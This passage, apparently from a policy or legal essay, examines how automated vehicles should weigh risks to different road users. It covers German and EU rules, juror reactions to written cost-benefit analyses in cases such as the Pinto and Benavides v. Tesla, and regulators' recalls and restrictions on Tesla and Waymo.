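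The Act doesn't mention fault. Running a red light is something a person does, not a personal characteristic like age, so the ban in (c) probably doesn't apply to it. If so, (c) would still allow the Munich planner to give less weight to risks that people brought on themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues also think this might deter pedestrians from stepping in front of a self-driving car on purpose because they know it will stop.

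Discounting the lives of pedestrians who cross on red seems unlikely to deter people from stepping out as a prank to make cars brake. A pedestrian who has never heard of the discount can't respond to it, and the car will still brake whenever braking is enough to avoid a collision. A fine would deter the prank more directly. Fines for pedestrians are small, so a car that largely ignored the life of someone who crossed on red would impose a much harsher penalty than any court could.

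Fairness is a better argument, at least for a small discount on the rule-breaker's risk. If two people face nearly the same risk and only one broke the rules, it is hard to see why the other should be the one harmed. With a discount of 10 per cent, the car would protect the person who obeyed the law unless the rule-breaker's risk was at least 11 per cent higher, so the discount would decide close cases while the rule-breaker's safety still counted.

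### Inside and outside the car

The Ethics Commission imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver can go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer has made that choice for the person inside. The Commission finds this troubling even when the programmer chooses correctly, because it lets someone else decide that a person should die. It concludes that the law can't oblige people in a car to give up their lives for others.

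But the people in the car must also not sacrifice anyone uninvolved. If the children count as uninvolved, the two principles conflict in the Commission's example, and neither determines where the car should steer.

Under the decree, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of others must not give those others lower priority than the occupants. Kirchmair traces this "Mercedes rule" to the Mercedes executive who seemed to promise in 2016 that the company's cars would save their passengers first. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles contains nearly the same rule, along with the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics.

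Both versions stop a manufacturer from favouring passengers, but neither explicitly stops it from favouring everyone else. A planner that ignored its passengers would still be hard to defend, because the decree gives the safety of occupants the highest priority, alongside that of other people. Such a planner also produced the highest total risk in the simulations with an "altruistic" cost function.

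The case for favouring passengers is that they have trusted the car with their lives and can't steer it themselves. The case for favouring pedestrians is that they gain nothing from the trip, didn't agree to the risk, and have no seat belt or airbag. A car that gives equal injuries equal weight, whoever suffers them, already accounts for much of this lack of protection. It takes more care around pedestrians because a given collision injures them far more severely than it does passengers.

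### Age and the Moral Machine

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* contains an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the Ethics Commission. The interview, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", opens with the case of a car that must hit either a child or an older person. Rule 9, the German Act and the EU regulation all forbid the car from choosing by age.

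The best argument for counting age is that a child who dies may lose 75 years of life and an 80-year-old perhaps 10. Health services in some countries already count the years that a treatment is likely to add. But a doctor has much more information about a patient than a car's planning software can get from half a second of sensor data. The same reasoning would also give less weight to people with serious illnesses and to many disabled people. A ban on all such distinctions is easier to defend than a list of acceptable ones.

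Public opinion seemed to favour the young. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, showed visitors 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and in whether they were crossing legally.

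*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, made by people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. On average, they also spared dogs more often than criminals. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, as was the preference for people over pets in a group that included much of Latin America.

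German law matches the first preference, leaves the second open and forbids the car to act on the third. That prohibition alone is a good reason not to turn the answers into weights.

The experiment also had flaws as a survey. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. They knew for certain who would die, and even who was a doctor or homeless, which no car could tell. They also had to favour one group over the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to treat the two sides equally, and most did so for traits such as age, sex and social status. Kirchmair adds that such surveys mostly treat people's judgments as the answer, whereas Foot and Thomson were trying to explain them. He still thinks lawmakers shouldn't ignore a strong and valid result.

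Later researchers asked about risks instead of certain deaths. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder and colleagues asked 1,638 people, across two studies, about a car that could stay in its lane or swerve, with a known or unknown chance of hitting someone either way. Participants tended to see an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected loss. After a collision, they also judged staying in the lane more leniently than swerving. These findings somewhat support Gerdes's duty to brake, though they may show only that people blame action more than inaction.

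In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied ordinary traffic rather than emergencies. They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of road scenes and asked how a self-driving car should drive through them. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to make others safer, and didn't simply minimise the chance of a collision. The Americans surveyed in 2015 were less willing to put themselves at risk. People may be more willing to accept a small risk than to give up their lives, or they may find it easier to be generous when the risk is only in a picture.

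Even if a planner is banned from weighting deaths by age, it may protect older people more because the same impact is more likely to kill them. An impact that kills 10 per cent of 30-year-olds might kill 30 per cent of 80-year-olds. A planner that estimated those risks accurately and gave each death the same weight would give the older person three times as much protection. It is unclear whether German law would treat this as weighting by a personal characteristic. The EU regulation says that the car should take the vulnerability of road users into account, which might cover frailty or might only mean the difference between a cyclist and someone in a car. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving age out of their harm formula, but their planner therefore underestimates the danger to old people.

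In Germany, the car also couldn't give the child on the two-lane road a higher weight than an adult on the basis of her age. It could still slow down when it saw her on the pavement, because children are more likely to run out, which changes the probability of a collision rather than the weight given to her. German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children and older people, and the decree requires the car to recognise and follow special speed requirements near schools.

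### Who dies across a fleet

All these rules concern a moment when the car can't keep everyone safe. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care...* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that the more important choices are statistical. A bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a car, protects the car but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. No driver with a bull bar chooses to kill anyone, and it may be impossible to prove that a particular victim would have lived without it. European regulators restricted bull bars anyway, based on the overall pattern of injuries.

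Driving software can shift risk in the same way. Suppose a fleet kills 20 passengers and 20 cyclists a year. An update moves the cars slightly away from trucks and towards cyclists, and the next year 15 passengers and 27 cyclists die. Nobody reading the logs would find a car choosing between a passenger and a cyclist, yet the company has in effect traded the lives of seven cyclists for those of five passengers. The German rules on unavoidable danger would hardly apply, since on each trip the car was just keeping its lane position. Risk can also shift without a change in the weights. If a car's sensors miss children more often than adults, more children will die even though the planner gives everyone equal weight.

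Bonnefon also chaired the expert group that wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which the European Commission published in September 2020. The group treated dilemmas as a limit case of risk management rather than a separate problem. It doubted that a car could easily switch from reducing risk in general to solving a dilemma, so it prescribed no solution and wanted the public involved in finding one. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations requirement that automated vehicles "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which is even vaguer about who should bear the risk.

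The European group was more definite about categories of road user. It would let cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other people. This distinguishes between kinds of victim by how exposed they are, not by who they are. The group also recommended that no category of road user be in more danger from automated vehicles than from conventional ones.

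A regulator could check that from accident statistics without seeing any of the weights. But it is a minimum standard. If human drivers would have killed 40 cyclists over the same distance, the fleet in the example would meet it both before and after the update that led to seven cyclists' deaths.

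## Do juries punish firms that write weights down?

Accident statistics can show how a fleet spreads its risks, but someone who sues after a crash can demand the weights. Before an American trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery. Lemley and Casey think this makes weights risky to keep. A car that trades one danger against another needs a finite value for a life, so its maker has to write that value down, and jurors may then punish the maker for having it.

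Lemley and Casey's argument depends on how people judge intent. Deciding to hit a pedestrian seems worse than hitting one through inattention, even if every other choice would have done more harm. A planner's weights are a written record of such a decision. Lemley and Casey therefore warn of a feedback loop in which a company sets its weights by predicting what juries will award, and setting them makes juries think worse of the company. They cite a *New Yorker* article by Malcolm Gladwell about the Ford Pinto as evidence that juries behave this way.

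### Two fuel-tank memos

In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that figure in 1981.

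In the popular account, Ford calculated in a memo that letting people burn was cheaper than fixing the Pinto for $11 a car. The memo valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of about $49.5 million. An $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137.5 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered cars and light trucks from the whole American industry, not the Pinto in particular, and it didn't deal with rear-end crashes. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. The judge kept the memo out of the trial, so the jury never saw it. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000) still said that Ford had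 rejected an $11 change to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

The jurors did hear that Ford knew of cheap ways to protect the fuel tank and had delayed using them. The appeal court accused the company of "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". So the jurors punished a trade-off they could infer from Ford's conduct, without seeing a written value for a life.

*Anderson v. General Motors* supports Lemley and Casey better. On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind in Los Angeles. The Malibu caught fire, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend were burned. Their lawyers had a 1973 memo by Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer. Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires by $200,000, divided the result by 41 million cars on the road and got about $2.40 a car. The lawyers compared this with $8.59 a car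 for a safer design. General Motors denied that the memo had influenced the design.

In 1999, the jury awarded about $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and the company later settled. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's written analysis of fire risks and design costs. But the jurors had also heard about six people trapped in a burning car, and we can't tell from a single verdict how much the analysis added to the award.

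The memos also used a very low value for a life. The current official value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, is a little under $2 million in 1973 money. At that value, the 180 deaths in Ford's memo would by themselves have come to more than $300 million, over twice the cost of the change. Ivey's figure would have been more than $20 a car, well above $8.59. By this rough estimate, both calculations would have favoured the safer design. The *Anderson* jurors may therefore have objected partly to how low the value was, and not only to the idea of putting a value on a life.

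### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi tested whether jurors treat a company more leniently when it uses a better figure for the value of a life. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits and decided against it, while in others it had done no such analysis. The value the company placed on a life also varied.

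The mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had analysed the trade-off. Even a sound analysis didn't protect it, and Viscusi found that the penalty was larger when the company followed government practice and used a higher value for a life. He thinks the company's number acted as an anchor, a figure that people start from when they have to choose their own.

Suppose a repair would cost $20 million and save four lives. A company that values a life at $1 million would put the benefit at $4 million, and one that values a life at $4 million would put it at $16 million. Both would reject the repair, though the second would have spent up to four times as much to save the same people. But jurors in a case against the second company would hear the $16 million figure, and a smaller award may not feel to them like a punishment.

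If awards follow the company's own number, the feedback loop has a simple form. Let *C* be the compensation for a death, *W* the weight the company writes down, in dollars, and *k* the average punitive award as a share of *W*. A company that sets *W* equal to what it expects to pay for a death needs:

$$W = C + kW, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{C}{1-k}$$

With *C* at $5 million and *k* at 0.5, the weight settles at $10 million. With *k* at 0.8, it settles at $25 million. If *k* is 1 or more, it never settles, because each increase in the weight raises the expected award by at least as much. A legal cap on punitive damages would stop this. If the cap were three times the compensation, the company would pay at most $20 million in this example, whatever weight it wrote down.

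A car with a weight of $20 million would drive more carefully than one with a weight of $5 million, which might be good. But the company could also avoid punishment by doing no analysis.

Viscusi's later *Punitive Damages* (2002) reports two experiments with mock jurors. In the first, jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the amount depended on how the trial presented the analysis. In the second, they could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors than jurors and were less inclined to think that any risk is too much. That fits the Ford and General Motors cases, where judges cut the awards. This last study, like the first study, used almost 500 jury-eligible people, so the two may share a sample.

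Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar reaction outside the courtroom. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital money. People thought worse of the administrator for taking a long time to decide, even when the administrator chose to save the child. When the choice was between two children, however, they thought better of an administrator who took longer.

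On the two-lane road, the weights for the child and the head-on crash compare harm to some people with harm to others, and they need no dollar figure. If jurors react as Tetlock's participants did, they may respect a company that made that comparison carefully, but they are more likely to resent the weights that set the car's speed past a school, because those compare a child's safety with a passenger's time.

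There are reasons to be cautious about the mock-jury evidence. Reading a short case alone is very different from sitting through weeks of testimony and then arguing with other jurors. In its 2008 ruling on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of such research, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon had paid for part of the research. And in a real trial, a lawyer would attack a company that did no analysis for its ignorance, which nobody does in a written scenario.

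### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

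In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

A written trade-off between lives and money does not appear to have played any part. Judge Beth Bloom explained before the trial why the jury could consider punitive damages, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The NTSB had recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla could have done this but hadn't, and it had made public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's risks and limitations. A jury could find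 that it had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". Ford faced much the same accusation, but Bloom cited no memo that puts a price on a life among her reasons for allowing punitive damages.

The plaintiffs argued at trial that Tesla had done too little analysis. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), they said the company had failed to study whether drivers complied with the system, how fast they would have to react, and how Autopilot coped with poor roads. In its defence, Tesla cited written records that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and had improved the warnings. This failed to persuade the jury, but nothing suggests that the analysis itself made the award larger.

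Tesla blames the size of the award on other things, including the plaintiffs' claims that it had tampered with crash data. It also objects that their lawyer told the jury the company was worth roughly $77 billion, or $33.7 million for each day since the crash. If the jury anchored on that figure, it was using a measure of Tesla's wealth rather than a number from its engineers.

The case involved trade-offs that jurors can object to even if nobody produced a formula for them. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Autopilot also shut itself off for the rest of a trip when a driver ignored repeated warnings. McGee had triggered this lockout 23 times in three months, and he often got around it by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on. A stricter lockout would have annoyed drivers, but this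 one let a distracted driver continue.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, partly over Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is normally three times the compensation. Counting only Tesla's share of the compensation would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million. The judge counted the full $129 million, which raises the limit to $387 million and allows the punitive award to stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than $42.6 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not seem to have ruled since.

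Two other recent cases resemble *Benavides*. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The plaintiffs had alleged a defective product and misleading claims about Autopilot. The settlement terms are confidential. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home. The NTSB has since found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. These reports don't mention a written value for a life.

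These cases can't show whether juries punish firms that write weights down, partly because a company with an embarrassing memo has the strongest reason to settle before a jury sees it. The cases also all involve driver assistance, where jurors can put much of the blame on the driver. If a robotaxi stays in its lane and hits a child, there is no driver to blame, and the family's lawyers will probably ask for the weights.

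### The defence that the law invites

A company can reply that the law requires the comparison that jurors supposedly punish. Under the risk-utility test, one of two tests Florida courts use for defective design, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. This is close to Hand's test for negligence. A company would find it hard to answer such a claim without showing how much the alternative would have cost or what other dangers it would have created.

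Tesla's supporters make this argument openly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would have made the car more likely to brake unnecessarily, which could cause the car behind to hit it. Uber faced the same choice when it added its one-second pause before braking. The Chamber cites a 2004 Viscusi paper on very large punitive awards to make a point about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that the danger was obvious beforehand. His 2000 study would have been the natural one to cite if the jury had punished Tesla for a written risk analysis.

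But the Chamber wrote its brief for appeal judges, who seem more receptive to such arguments than jurors. Besides the risk-utility test, there is also the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Well-chosen weights help a firm less under this test, because many people would expect the car not to hit the child.

Punitive damages require more than a defect. In Florida, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Intentional misconduct means that the company knew its conduct was wrong and knew that injury to the claimant was highly probable. A table of weights and probabilities proves that the company knew about a risk, but the probability of hurting any particular person is tiny. Over hundreds of millions of miles, however, the company can be almost certain that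 its cars will hurt somebody, and the plaintiff's lawyer will stress that.

### Following a public standard

If a regulator or standards body published the weights, a company could say it had only followed them. Tesla argues something similar, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its brief that a manufacturer that complies with industry standards has shown concern for safety and shouldn't face punitive damages. A Florida appeal court reached nearly that result in February 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, finding that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards.

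Judge Bloom was not persuaded, because the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage with less evidence. The plaintiffs in her case could show that Tesla had known of the danger and that other manufacturers had found a way to avoid it. Cadillac, for example, already restricted its system to suitable roads. The judge also declined Tesla's request to tell the jury that meeting industry standards ruled out punitive damages.

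So compliance is useful evidence but not a reliable defence. Viscusi's experiment suggests that it may even fail to persuade jurors when the standard is a government value for a life. A legislature could make compliance a reliable defence. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have allowed punitive damages against makers of advanced driving systems only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026. The Autopilot standard mainly made the driver responsible for watching the road, which can't help a company whose car has no driver.

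The fear of juries is also largely American. Germany has no civil juries and no punitive damages, and its rules on driverless cars require the software to weigh risks. A German manufacturer that wrote nothing down would find it harder to show that it had complied.

### Weights that nobody can read

A company worried about juries might prefer a learned planner whose weights no one can find. Lemley and Casey expect some firms to hide profitable misconduct, and they note that even the designers may be unable to explain why a learned system acted as it did. They also admit that almost nothing is known about how jurors will react to harm from a system they can't understand.

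Training a planner by reinforcement learning still leaves a document, the reward function, which can look worse than a table of injuries. In Apple's simulated driver, a crash at 45 mph cancelled the points for about a minute of driving. If a company used such a reward in a real car, a lawyer could tell the jury that it had trained the car to treat a child's death like a one-minute delay. Its engineers would have to explain that a crash also ended the run, that the numbers were for training the software, and that they had tested the finished driver separately, which could sound like an excuse even if it were all true.

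A system that only copies human drivers may have no such number. But the company could then face the same complaint as Tesla, that it sold a car without studying how the car would behave in an emergency. If the company had compared the injuries from braking and swerving, it could at least show the jury why the car stayed in its lane.

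## What courts and regulators can order

Damages compensate people for a crash that has already happened, but parents and neighbours may also want the car to drive differently before another one occurs. A court could order that with an injunction, and a company that ignored it would be in contempt. Lemley and Casey expect judges to find such orders hard to write, but they expect a robot to comply once somebody has turned one into code. American regulators have changed how real cars drive several times since 2022, mostly without going to court.

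### Recalls and permit conditions

A recall is the closest equivalent to a nationwide injunction. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA and fix it for free, and for driving software the fix is usually a download. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and ask a court to enforce it.

It seldom needs to go that far. NHTSA warned Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses, that failing to answer its questions could bring an injunction or fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The fines are capped at about $139 million, which a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach. For a company owned by Google's parent, the publicity and the risk of an ordered recall probably matter more than the fines.

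A recall differs from an injunction mainly in that the company, rather than a court, writes it. The company describes the defect and chooses the remedy, and NHTSA may later ask whether the remedy worked.

A state permit gives a regulator more direct control. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules set out in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. Police can send the company a notice when a car commits a moving violation. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

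| | Injunction | Recall | Permit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A judge, at someone's request | Usually the company, sometimes NHTSA | A state regulator |
| Who chooses the remedy | The judge | The company | The regulator sets the limit and the company finds the fix |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Contempt of court | Fines or a court case | Loss of the permit |
| How it ends | The judge lifts it | The company reports that it has fixed the cars | The regulator is satisfied |

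Lemley and Casey also suggest that the law may need a "robot death penalty", which would permanently take a misbehaving robot offline. California came close to this with Cruise. According to a California State Assembly paper, the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

### A feature that Tesla could switch off

In 2020, Tesla let some cars running Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance software, roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The driver had to enable the feature, and the car used it only if visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it.

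Tesla's engineers had written into the software the kind of exception to the traffic code that human drivers make on their own. NHTSA wanted the code followed as written, so Tesla removed the exception in a recall.

The change was easy to code because a single feature produced the behaviour, and easy to check because a stopped car has a speed of zero. The same order would be harder to carry out now, because Tesla has since moved much of its driving to neural networks. These networks learn from human drivers, who roll through stop signs, and they have no rolling-stop feature to switch off. Engineers would have to train them on drivers who stop completely, or add a separate check on the paths they generate.

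### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars were supposed to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, as Texas law requires. They were also supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car yielding to a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

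The two instructions had not caused this problem until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025. The new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and it began to classify a car as being in the way when it wasn't. As a result, the cars started breaking the instruction about stop arms, even though nobody had changed it.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over keeping out of its way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

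Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 illegal school bus passings since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district recorded another violation on 1 December, when every affected car had the update.

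The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district had no power to order this, but said it was considering its legal options. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

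Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy had already been on all of them for more than three weeks, so the recall did not change how they drove. But it put the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

The next well-documented case occurred in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, during the hours when the district had wanted Waymo's cars off the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

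The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went past. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

Forty days earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain what its remote staff did around school buses and how they or the software decided that a car could proceed. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, adds that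 "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, and that the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March.

The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have counted violations for much longer afterwards, so the majority that came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. NHTSA had also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, a figure that would let it work out whether the cars now pass a smaller share of the buses they meet. The public evidence shows that the fix did not end the violations, but not whether it made them rarer.

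### Obeying the code and breaking the law

The car in the January case behaved as Lemley and Casey said a robot would. It stopped for what might be a school bus with active signals, sent a query to a remote worker, and drove on when the worker answered that it was not a school bus. Its instructions had the right priority, but the information it received was wrong. Whether a car obeys an order to stop for flashing lights depends on its cameras, the software that interprets the images and sometimes a remote worker, and a mistake by any of them can keep the car from stopping when it should.

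Compliance also becomes a matter of degree. A fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses and wrongly passed 20 would have obeyed 99.8 per cent of the time. A judge who had ordered a bus company's drivers to stop might treat one deliberate violation as contempt, but with software someone has to decide how many accidental violations are tolerable. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and in the January case the car behaved no worse than the five people who passed the same bus. But the district wanted the cars to obey the law, however often local drivers broke it.

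Lemley and Casey also warned that systems which learn are hard to direct, and this is true with a qualification. Waymo changed the software on every car within eight weeks of the first known case, but had difficulty making sure that the new behaviour covered situations the engineers had not foreseen and that the next release would not undo it.

Waymo had similar problems on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. It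 began to return to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision. On 6 November, a car also tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Giving construction zones a higher priority couldn't help a car that didn't recognise one, so after a company corrects a weight, the remaining errors may come from perception.

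On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. The order followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

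A car can obey this order reliably because a map shows which roads are freeways. It doesn't have to recognise cones or guess what a police officer wants. A car could also follow the Austin district's demand reliably, since it needed only a clock. Such orders are crude, but they avoid most of the translation problem that worried Lemley and Casey.

Waymo has itself started to use such limits as a remedy. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway driving in all its markets, though the order covered only California. Its new recall of 4,488 vehicles relies on that pause while engineers work on a permanent fix. Waymo had taken a similar step in April after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, it first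 kept its cars out of conditions in which they were more likely to meet such flooding. NHTSA acknowledged that recall but asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet described the final remedy. A judge ordering a repair might have set a deadline for it.

California's freeway ban may also slightly raise the risk to pedestrians while protecting construction workers. It moves cars onto streets with crossings, cyclists and parked cars, and American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than most other roads. Lemley and Casey worried about the opposite effect, that an order never to hit a pedestrian would send cars onto the freeway to avoid people. The ban may still be right, since workers in a closed lane reasonably expect no traffic there, but someone has to compare the risks to the two groups.

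### Ordering a result

Another way to avoid translating orders into code is to tell the company how safe the car must be and let it decide how to meet that standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without them. A company answers for how each authorised car drives. If the company falls short, the regulator can require specific corrections, fine it or suspend the car's authorisation.

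The Act is not yet fully in operation. In 2025, the government said it aimed to start small commercial pilots in spring 2026 and have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, ministers would set the level of safety and the company would choose the weights to reach it.

British courts already judge human drivers by what a competent and careful driver would do, but that standard doesn't settle the case of the child on the two-lane road, because a careful driver might brake or swerve. Judges are lenient with a person who has half a second to decide and chooses badly, in what English lawyers call the agony of the moment. A company that set its weights a year earlier can hardly claim that excuse, so the court would have to decide which choice was careful, or accept either.

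The United Nations has gone further in defining the careful driver numerically. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. The car must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. This requirement is close to Gerdes's duty to brake and involve no one else. The regulation's guidance on which collisions are preventable includes a model of a competent, careful driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

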